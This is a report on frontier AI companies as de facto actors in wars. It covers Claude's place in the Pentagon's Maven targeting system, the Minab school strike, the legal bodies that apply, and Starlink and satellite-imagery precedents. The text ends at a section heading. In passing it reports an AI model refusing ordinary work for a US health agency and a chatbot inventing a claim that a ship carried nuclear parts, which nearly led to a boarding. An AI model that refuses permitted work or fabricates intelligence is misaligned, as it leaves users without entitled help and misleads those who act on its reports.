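# Frontier AI developers as actors in wars and ceasefires: accountability, neutrality and legal exposure

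## How an AI company comes to take part in a war

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Armed forces now use these models in war, mostly to sort intelligence and plan operations. The companies are civilian businesses, but some continue to run or restrict a product while soldiers are using it to fight, and officials on both sides of a war have begun to describe these companies as participants.

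The best-documented case involves Anthropic, the California company that trains a model called Claude. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get Claude through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, supplied the computing infrastructure. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, built Claude into its Artificial Intelligence Platform, on systems accredited for classified work. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, language models reach the Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship targeting software, through that platform.

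An officer using Maven sees a map that combines data from many sensors. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. In the same program, the officer can select the target, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Officers can also ask a language model questions in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US forces were using Maven, with Claude inside it, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

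Claude is no longer part of that chain. Other developers have taken Anthropic's place at the start of it, and the rest is unchanged. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits Anthropic set on military use, and an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

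### Who does what along the chain

By training the model, the developer settles much of what it will do well, do badly or refuse to do. The developer also writes the usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses. After delivery, it may have little control over the model. The fullest evidence of this comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which a trial judge ruled for Anthropic a month before the appeals court ruled the other way. Nobody disputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed over the model. After that, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see what the military typed into it. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train and supply a new one. The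 government version included a tool that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic could therefore enforce its usage policy only through the contract.

A cloud host owns the data centres and operates the machines that run the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon both test the security of each new Claude model before the military approves it for use. The host is the supplier most exposed to physical attack, because its buildings stand in known places, some close to the fighting. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Völkerrechtsblog, *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?*, 2026).

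The integrator makes the model useful to soldiers by connecting it to the military's data, building the screens and deciding which tasks go to which piece of software. Palantir does this for Maven, which drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS. Palantir also runs the accredited environment, built on Amazon's infrastructure, in which Claude first operated, so one firm can hold more than one role. Its engineers traditionally work close to the client, setting up the software where people use it. An integrator therefore probably knows far more than the developer about what the model is doing on a given day.

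The military user, in practice a staff of many people, decides whom and what to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps in order. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers compile a database of possible targets, along with lists of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff write orders for individual units. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target. Specialists therefore call Maven a decision-support system, because it gathers and ranks information for people who then decide. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

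Claude's role in choosing targets is less certain. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps other modules work together and does not recommend targets. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for target identification, among other things. Both accounts could be right if officers used Claude to sift through potential targets that other software had found. The difference matters for the rest of this report because a firm that supplies an interface is less directly involved in a strike than a firm that supplies a list of targets.

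### When a supplier becomes an actor

In this report, a company is a de facto actor in a conflict when its choices change what happens in it (influence), the parties treat the company as a participant (treatment), and no formal status matches the part it plays (status gap). The term is descriptive and has no legal effect. Meeting all three tests does not by itself make a company a lawful target, and a company that meets none of them can still be sued.

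Influence has to be defined narrowly, or every supplier would have it. The designer of a missile, for example, fixes its range, which shapes any war in which an army fires it. So only the choices a company makes during the fighting count. An ordinary arms maker usually has few of these. Once it has delivered a shipment of shells, the army decides when, where and at whom to fire them, even if the maker later objects. The maker can refuse the next order. It may also keep some control through spare parts and repairs, more so with a fighter jet than with a shell, but this takes effect slowly and the army can anticipate it.

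A company that supplies a continuing service can keep changing it during a war. SpaceX, for example, operates the Starlink satellite network on which Ukraine's forces depend, and can change where a terminal works in the middle of a campaign. An AI company can supply a model either as a service or as a one-time delivery, like the shipment of shells. Claude, as the court found it on the Pentagon's systems, was close to a one-time delivery. OpenAI has described an arrangement closer to a service. Under the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the military gets the model only through the cloud, OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved, and OpenAI runs the safety software around the model and keeps full discretion over it. This is the company's own account, written to show that its red lines would hold. If it is accurate, OpenAI could change what an officer gets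 from the model during a war, which Anthropic could not do with Claude.

Unlike a shell, a delivered model can refuse a request because of how the developer trained it, even long after the developer has lost track of it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals with the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to resolve them. If an army had met the same refusals during an operation, a choice Anthropic made months earlier would have affected the fighting. By the limit set above, this counts as design rather than influence, though it is harder to classify than a missile's range because nobody can look up a model's refusals on a specification sheet.

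A developer's influence also depends on whether the customer can switch to another vendor. Earlier in 2026 Michael said that the Pentagon had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily replace it, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. By October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software in question and had every reason to play down any disruption. Still, both statements can be true. A developer has the most influence while its model is the only one cleared for the work, and that period can be short.

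The 2026 evidence on treatment comes from both sides of the war. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, describing a supplier as a rival decision-maker. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named eighteen American technology companies "legitimate targets", claimed that such firms were central to finding and tracking people for assassination, and told their employees to evacuate. The list ranged from Palantir and Google to Intel and Tesla, and its breadth is better evidence of Iran's wish to frighten American business than of what each company did. It changed nobody's legal position, but it increased the danger to the companies' employees, which is why treatment is one of the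 tests.

The status gap is the easiest of the three to show. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy, points out that only states can be parties to a war between states, so a company cannot be one. In a civil war a company could in principle become a party, but only by meeting the criteria for an organised armed group, and no AI developer resembles one. The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to captured supply contractors who accompany an army, but that rule protects individuals in the field and does not cover a company whose engineers work far from the fighting.

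### Four bodies of law

Since no single legal status covers the company, lawyers have to analyse its position separately under several bodies of law. In a hypothetical case, an officer of state A approves a strike on a building that the developer's software has classified as an arms depot, but the building turns out to be a clinic. The developer's engineers work in A, and the model runs in a data centre in state B, which is not at war.

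International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to a war fight and whom and what they may attack. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a party's armed forces. They may fight, and the enemy may attack them. Everyone else is a civilian, and nobody may attack a civilian "unless and for such time as" that person takes a direct part in hostilities. If in doubt, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. *The Business of Battle* (Horowitz, 2024) explains that technology workers are therefore civilians unless they belong to the armed forces or to an organised group fighting for one side. Lawyers widely accept that making and selling weapons is not direct participation, and Greipl and colleagues extend this to making and selling cyber tools.

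IHL similarly divides objects into civilian objects and military objectives. A building or a server becomes a military objective only when it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring the attacker a definite advantage. Military use alone does not meet this test, and Horowitz gives the example of a company that supports an army's medical services, whose property would not qualify. In the invented case, IHL governs both whether the officer took enough care before hitting the clinic and whether A's enemy may strike back at the engineers. In principle, IHL binds the company's employees as individuals when their acts are part of the conflict, but not the company itself. *From hackers to tech companies*, a summary of the same study by Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), advises firms to separate, as far as possible, the systems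 armies use from those that serve civilians.

Under the law of neutrality, a state that stays out of a war between other states, as B does here, has duties towards both sides and rights against them. A's enemy may complain that B is failing in those duties by letting a data centre on its soil serve A's targeting. This is a complaint by one state against another. Some companies call themselves neutral, but only a state can be neutral in this legal sense. If A's enemy considered bombing the data centre, IHL would constrain it, as would the United Nations Charter, which sharply restricts the use of force on the territory of a state that is not at war.

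The law of state responsibility determines which wrongful acts count as a state's own. The officer in the example belongs to A's armed forces, so A is responsible for the strike regardless of who built the software. The company's conduct also counts as A's if the company acted on A's instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed for decades about how much control is required, but paying or equipping a private group is not enough. Whether or not it controls the company, A must not encourage or assist civilians in breaking IHL, and it must take reasonable steps to stop civilians under its authority, including technology workers, from doing so.

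In a civil case, the families of patients in the clinic might sue the developer or the integrator for damages in a national court. In a criminal case, prosecutors might charge the officer with a war crime, or charge an employee with complicity, which means knowingly or purposely helping someone else to commit one. Some legal systems also allow prosecutors to charge the company itself. These cases depend on what the supplier knew and did, so a developer could lose one even if its engineers kept their full protection from attack. Because IHL places no direct duties on companies, a victim seeking damages from the developer itself would mostly have to rely on national law.

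## What AI models did in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Most of those legal questions depend on what the software showed an officer in a particular strike and what the officer did with that information. Much is known about the general design of the Maven Smart System because the Pentagon and Palantir have both demonstrated it publicly. It is much harder to establish what the system did on a given day, and harder still to establish what the language model inside it did.

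### How Maven turns data into a strike

Maven collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, many of them in incompatible formats, and then combines them into a single map. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's first director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that same month that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems, and that people had been moving detections between them by hand.

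The next step is detection. Maven's computer-vision models mark possible targets in images, and analysts have to check the labels. The military wants help with this step because there is so much imagery. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's pictures from its satellites. Targets can also enter Maven from a military database. The school in Minab entered this way, because somebody had recorded the building as an enemy site years earlier.

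Officers then sort the candidates into lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). For each target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out the strike, and Maven can also suggest a direction of attack and a munition. A human approves the strike and sends the order from the same screen. Afterwards, drones and satellites show the damage. According to Klare, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

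Several tools on Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform add a language model to this chain, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they have uploaded. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on information about a particular organisation, and Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build small functions that use a language model. A library of disclosure rules also helps officials decide what intelligence they may share with allies. In a demonstration Palantir published in March 2026, users could ask an assistant questions in ordinary English about objects that another firm's software had detected. In a second demonstration, the assistant recommended possible next steps.

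Computer vision finds the tank in the video, not a language model like Claude. CSIS's account of weapon matching refers to a recommendation algorithm and doesn't mention a language model. Claude was used to read, summarise and suggest. The suggesting is hard to classify, because an assistant that reads thousands of detections and proposes what to do about them could affect which targets an officer looks at first, even if other software ranks them. Palantir's demonstrations show that Maven can work this way, but they are not evidence that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used it this way in Iran.

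An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that, by their estimate, language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also says programmers may have used Claude to write some of Maven's code, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this.

### The campaign against Iran

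In the first 24 hours of the war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but doesn't explain how it worked out the earlier capacity, so the figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude. In a more specific comparison, from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. The saving in staff is impressive, but it was shown only in exercises, and CSIS gives no error rate for either group.

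By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. It described all of them as legitimate military targets. The New York Times and others reported that some civilian facilities had been destroyed. The White House count averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

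Public statements and a court record make it very likely that officers using Maven had Claude available when the war began. Officials have confirmed the use of AI in general. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said on 11 March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, and Stanley has described Maven's functions in public. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic's, and the court record in Anthropic's lawsuit shows that the Pentagon had Claude on its systems.

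The evidence about what officers asked Claude to do is much weaker. It comes from press reports, which disagree about whether Claude helped to identify targets. Klare makes the strongest claim, that merging Claude with Maven gave users better targeting options, including the ranked lists and the rapid new lists after a strike. But Klare credits the combined system, and Palantir's software might produce such lists without Claude. Nobody has published the questions officers typed in or the answers they got. Anthropic could not supply them either, because it could not see how the military used Claude.

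The war was still going on in late September 2026, and the Pentagon has committed more firmly to Maven since the fighting began. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Maven to be made a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, in the 2027 financial year. The switch to other developers' models does not settle what Claude did in the opening weeks, when the campaign was most intense.

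### Venezuela and Gaza

The public evidence is thinner still for the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. CSIS, which dates the capture to February, notes press reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation through a Palantir system, but adds that the reports do not specify which system. Claude's task is also unknown, and summarising background documents for the planners would be a very different kind of involvement from helping to track Maduro's movements during the raid. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that someone used Claude in connection with the operation, but not to say that Claude guided it.

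In Gaza, the Israeli military used OpenAI's models indirectly, through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The Associated Press reported in February 2025, from internal company data, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, and that staff could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.

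The usage figures measure only volume. They do not separate OpenAI's models from Microsoft's or show how much of the work was related to choosing targets. The account of the officer, whom the AP did not name, provides some of this missing information. The officer also described a mistake. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher can also mean "payment". A machine mistranslated it and the person checking the translation did not notice at first, which could have put people who were talking about money on a target list. It is unclear whose model made the error.

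OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but it admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, which limits what the review can prove. Microsoft later withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit over the surveillance of Palestinians. If the AP's account is right, OpenAI's models probably helped to prepare intelligence that Israeli targeting staff could use, under a contract that did not include OpenAI.

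### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. Staff had heard about attacks elsewhere in Iran and were calling parents to collect their children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some earlier counts exceed 170.

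The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that the school was later separated from the compound. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but reporters who examined this school found no sign of military use.

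The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong, though the government has never formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found American forces at fault, an unnamed official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). Another official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, according to a reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports both men's remarks.

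Amnesty International UK concluded that guided weapons had directly struck the school building and twelve other structures in the compound, so a stray missile does not explain the strike. In September the UN mission came to the same view and also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the US had acted recklessly, according to passages quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the American account because US officials did not respond to its requests.

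The fullest account of why a school was on the list comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account.

Outdated data is the best-supported part of the explanation. US databases had listed the site as a military facility for years, and nobody corrected the entry when it became a school. One analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. When Bloomberg asked about the databases' flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees them, did not answer directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts, according to The Decoder.

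Human review then failed to catch the error. Over several years, the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch. The administration had also demanded an overwhelming first assault, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra checks.

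The site was already labelled as a Revolutionary Guards facility when it went from the database into Maven with other candidates. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and the recommendation then went to the reviewers. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command relied on Maven too heavily, and some expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

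Some officials had given a different account in March, telling the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime. The two accounts can be reconciled if Maven did what Palantir built it to do but the people using it believed it did more. In both accounts, the label was wrong before Maven ranked anything, and a planner with a paper list from the same database could have picked the same building. It is impossible to know whether slower work would have given someone time to look up the building on Google Maps.

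No public finding connects the strike to Claude. Torpey's account of the failures concerns Maven and does not name Claude, and the recommendation could have come from a part of Maven that doesn't use a language model. In simulated trials that the testing company Vals AI reported in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target 69 to 72 percent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). These results are a good reason to worry about using such a model to identify targets, but they are not evidence about the February strike, because Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Maven could have been running then.

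The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools played, and got no public answer. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

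### What speed does to human review

Both sides of the argument about AI targeting agree that a person approves each strike. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that Cooper has said humans always make the final decision on targets. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab too. He is probably right, but a person can approve a target after an hour's research or after a glance at a screen, so human approval is very little evidence of a careful review.

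Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, warned that human approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without checking it. The account of Minab from Bloomberg's sources fits this description quite closely, since some staff apparently assumed that the software had done a check that nobody had done. The mistranslation case reported by the AP is similar, except that the error came to light in time.

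In another case from the Iran war, Torpey relates that a special operations analyst used a chatbot that made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The error at Minab began with an outdated record that somebody could have looked up, but the claim about the ship had no such record behind it, so a reviewer would have had to ask where it came from.

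Critics also question Maven's accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures that put it at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Palantir and the military have changed the system a great deal since then. The figures also concern recognition, which was not the problem at Minab, because a person or machine looking at a recent picture of the school would have had a fair chance of noticing the football pitch.

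The numbers alone do not show how much review the first day's targets got, because nobody has published how many people worked on the list or for how long. If a cell of 20 people, like the one in the army exercise, had to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would get just under half an hour of one person's time. Central Command surely had more people, and it could prepare much of the list before the war, since the United States and Israel chose when to attack. That choice also meant that Iranian missiles were not forcing the planners to rush their check of a building that had stood in the same place for years.

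The military's best reply is that the software gives people more time to think. If analysts no longer spend 97 percent of their day gathering data, they can spend that time on judgement, and commanders can, in Cooper's words, "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSIS similarly writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, though its evidence covers only speed and staffing. The argument is sound, but the result depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. On 28 February they seem mostly to have chosen more targets, and they had almost none of the specialists whose job was to look for schools.

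Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

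These changes address the failure at Minab quite directly, and a check against public maps might well have saved the school. They also make officers more dependent on Maven. Before the strike, some officers wrongly believed that the software would warn them about bad records. Now it sometimes will, so they have more reason to trust a target that appears without a warning. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, and if the new checks miss an error in a record, the target will appear to officers to have passed them.

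## When satellite, cloud and cyber companies changed the course of operations

Since 2022, companies that sell satellite links, satellite images and cloud storage have changed or withdrawn their services during fighting, mostly in Ukraine. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has altered a battle by doing the same with its model, so these companies offer the closest available precedent for how much a supplier can do during a war and who can overrule it.

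### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, an internet service that connects terminals about the size of a pizza box to thousands of satellites in low orbit. Ukraine asked Musk for the service two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and he switched it on within hours. Ukrainian troops later used it to talk to their commanders, aim artillery and watch drone video. SpaceX can limit the signal area by area, which engineers call geofencing.

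In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones probably lost contact because they entered an area that already had no Starlink service. Musk said that nobody had ever activated coverage there, but according to a Washington Post correction quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, he disabled it before the attack. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Snopes (2023) recounts that Isaacson corrected himself within days to say that the Ukrainians had mistakenly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk refused their request to turn it on.

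Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He first said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Days later he said that US sanctions on Crimea prohibited the service without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on (The Kyiv Independent). Snopes asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions applied and got no reply. The sanctions might explain why Crimea had no coverage in the first place, but Musk's own account of the night is mostly about escalation, a risk he judged for himself.

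In a less famous but more serious episode that autumn, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage over parts of Kherson and Donetsk, regions that Ukraine was trying to retake, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Three people familiar with the order described it; one dated it to 30 September 2022 and the others to around then. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connections, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later retook the town.

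SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The evidence for a shutdown is still fairly strong, because the three people who described the order and the Ukrainians who lost their connections gave matching accounts from opposite ends of the network. The evidence on its effect is weaker. A signals specialist remembered an outage lasting several hours and a drone expert remembered one lasting several days, so they may have been describing different places or different failures. Encirclements fail for many reasons, and only two people linked this one's failure to Starlink.

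The three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Some senior US officials shared that fear. Musk had been talking to the Biden administration for weeks, but nobody has produced a government instruction to cut the service. Ukrainian officials panicked and called the Pentagon, but got few explanations. They had nobody else to appeal to, since SpaceX was then supplying much of the service at its own expense.

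American politicians objected to the Crimea decision only when the biography appeared, a year after the event. Senator Jack Reed said that no private citizen could "have the last word" on national security, according to Fortune (2023). Another Fortune article (2023) reported that the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, had asked whether military contracts should state that the buyer may use a product in war. By then the Pentagon was already paying for Ukraine's coverage, under an agreement signed in mid-2023 that one research firm valued at $537 million.

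### The Starlink limits of 2026

Russia never had a licence for Starlink, but buyers brought terminals in through third countries and registered them to front men (Kolomychenko, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, 2026). At the end of 2025, Russian troops began attaching terminals to attack drones that could reach 80 kilometres behind the lines. One special unit used drones guided by live video to hit moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro road, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas (Meduza, *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink*, 2026).

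SpaceX and Ukraine responded together. SpaceX first made terminals cut out above roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, just below the cruising speed of the drones, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. Ukraine's cabinet then approved a whitelist of verified terminals, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. Soldiers registered theirs through a military communications platform and civilians through a government portal or service centre, and SpaceX shut off the rest. The list was necessary because a terminal in a Russian trench looks much like one in a Ukrainian trench a few kilometres away, and only Ukraine knew which terminals were its own.

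On 1 February 2026 Musk posted that the steps "have worked". An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry called the result a disaster for Russia and said that all command of its troops had gone down. A source in Ukraine's General Staff reported only fewer assaults in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)). Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow city politician and an executive at a Russian broadcaster, complained of "a hellish mess" on his own side. His complaint is good evidence of disruption because he had no reason to flatter Ukraine. Kolomychenko's assessment that Russia suffered inefficiency rather than a collapse of command is the most convincing, since its troops still had radios and fibre-optic cable. Some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered also lost service.

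Ukraine's own drones could still fly fast because its military terminals had access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments. In mid-October 2026 that exemption stopped working. Fast-moving terminals began to lose their connection overnight and without warning, and troops cancelled missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. The limits also slowed the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against incoming Russian drones. Accounts of the cut-off speed vary from about 60 to 160 kilometres an hour. Nine senators wrote in a letter, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026), that Ukrainian tests on 14 October found a limit of about 100 kilometres an hour, while SpaceX acknowledged one of 160. Meduza describes a threshold that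 changed from day to day, which would explain most of the disagreement.

It is less clear who imposed the limits. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. Musk said on 15 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Ten days later, after full speed had returned, he contradicted this, writing "We simply enforced our terms" and adding that SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026).

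The White House account is better supported. It matches what American officials told Kyiv at the time and what Musk first said, though he had an obvious interest in shifting the blame. The timing also fits, because Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The limits could not have stopped those attacks directly, because Ukraine has no Starlink or Starshield access inside Russia, as the Institute for the Study of War noted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia*. If the refineries were the reason, someone was restricting one part of Ukraine's war effort to put pressure on Kyiv over another.

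Many more people were able to object than in 2022, but they achieved little. The nine senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined, calling the issue a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force (ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)). Two senior House Democrats, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), asked Hegseth who had authorised the limits and under what authority. In November two senators gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026)). When the company and the government each say the other is responsible, outsiders have trouble even identifying which decision to challenge.

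### The satellite images Washington withheld

In March 2025, Ukraine lost access to American commercial satellite images. Maxar, then the best-known American supplier, sold images to the US government, which shared them with allies through an online portal. After a public row between President Trump and President Zelensky in the Oval Office, the administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts on the portal. Maxar and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran the programme, both confirmed the suspension and said the government had made the decision.

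Suspending an account is technically easy, and it stops the user from opening the archive or getting new images. The user can still use images already downloaded. Ukraine used such images to find targets, plan long-range strikes and check the damage afterwards. The suspension lasted only days, until American and Ukrainian officials met in Saudi Arabia and Washington lifted the wider pause. Ukrainian troops were losing ground in Russia's Kursk region at the time, and some commentators blamed the cut in intelligence. But a Russian offensive was already under way, and nobody can separate its effect from the effects of losing commercial images and losing secret intelligence, or separate those two from each other.

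The suspended accounts belonged to a US government programme, so Maxar did not choose the suspension and probably could not have prevented it. Ukraine could usefully object only through diplomacy. Maxar's contracts with other customers continued, and Ukraine had other sources of imagery, including a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

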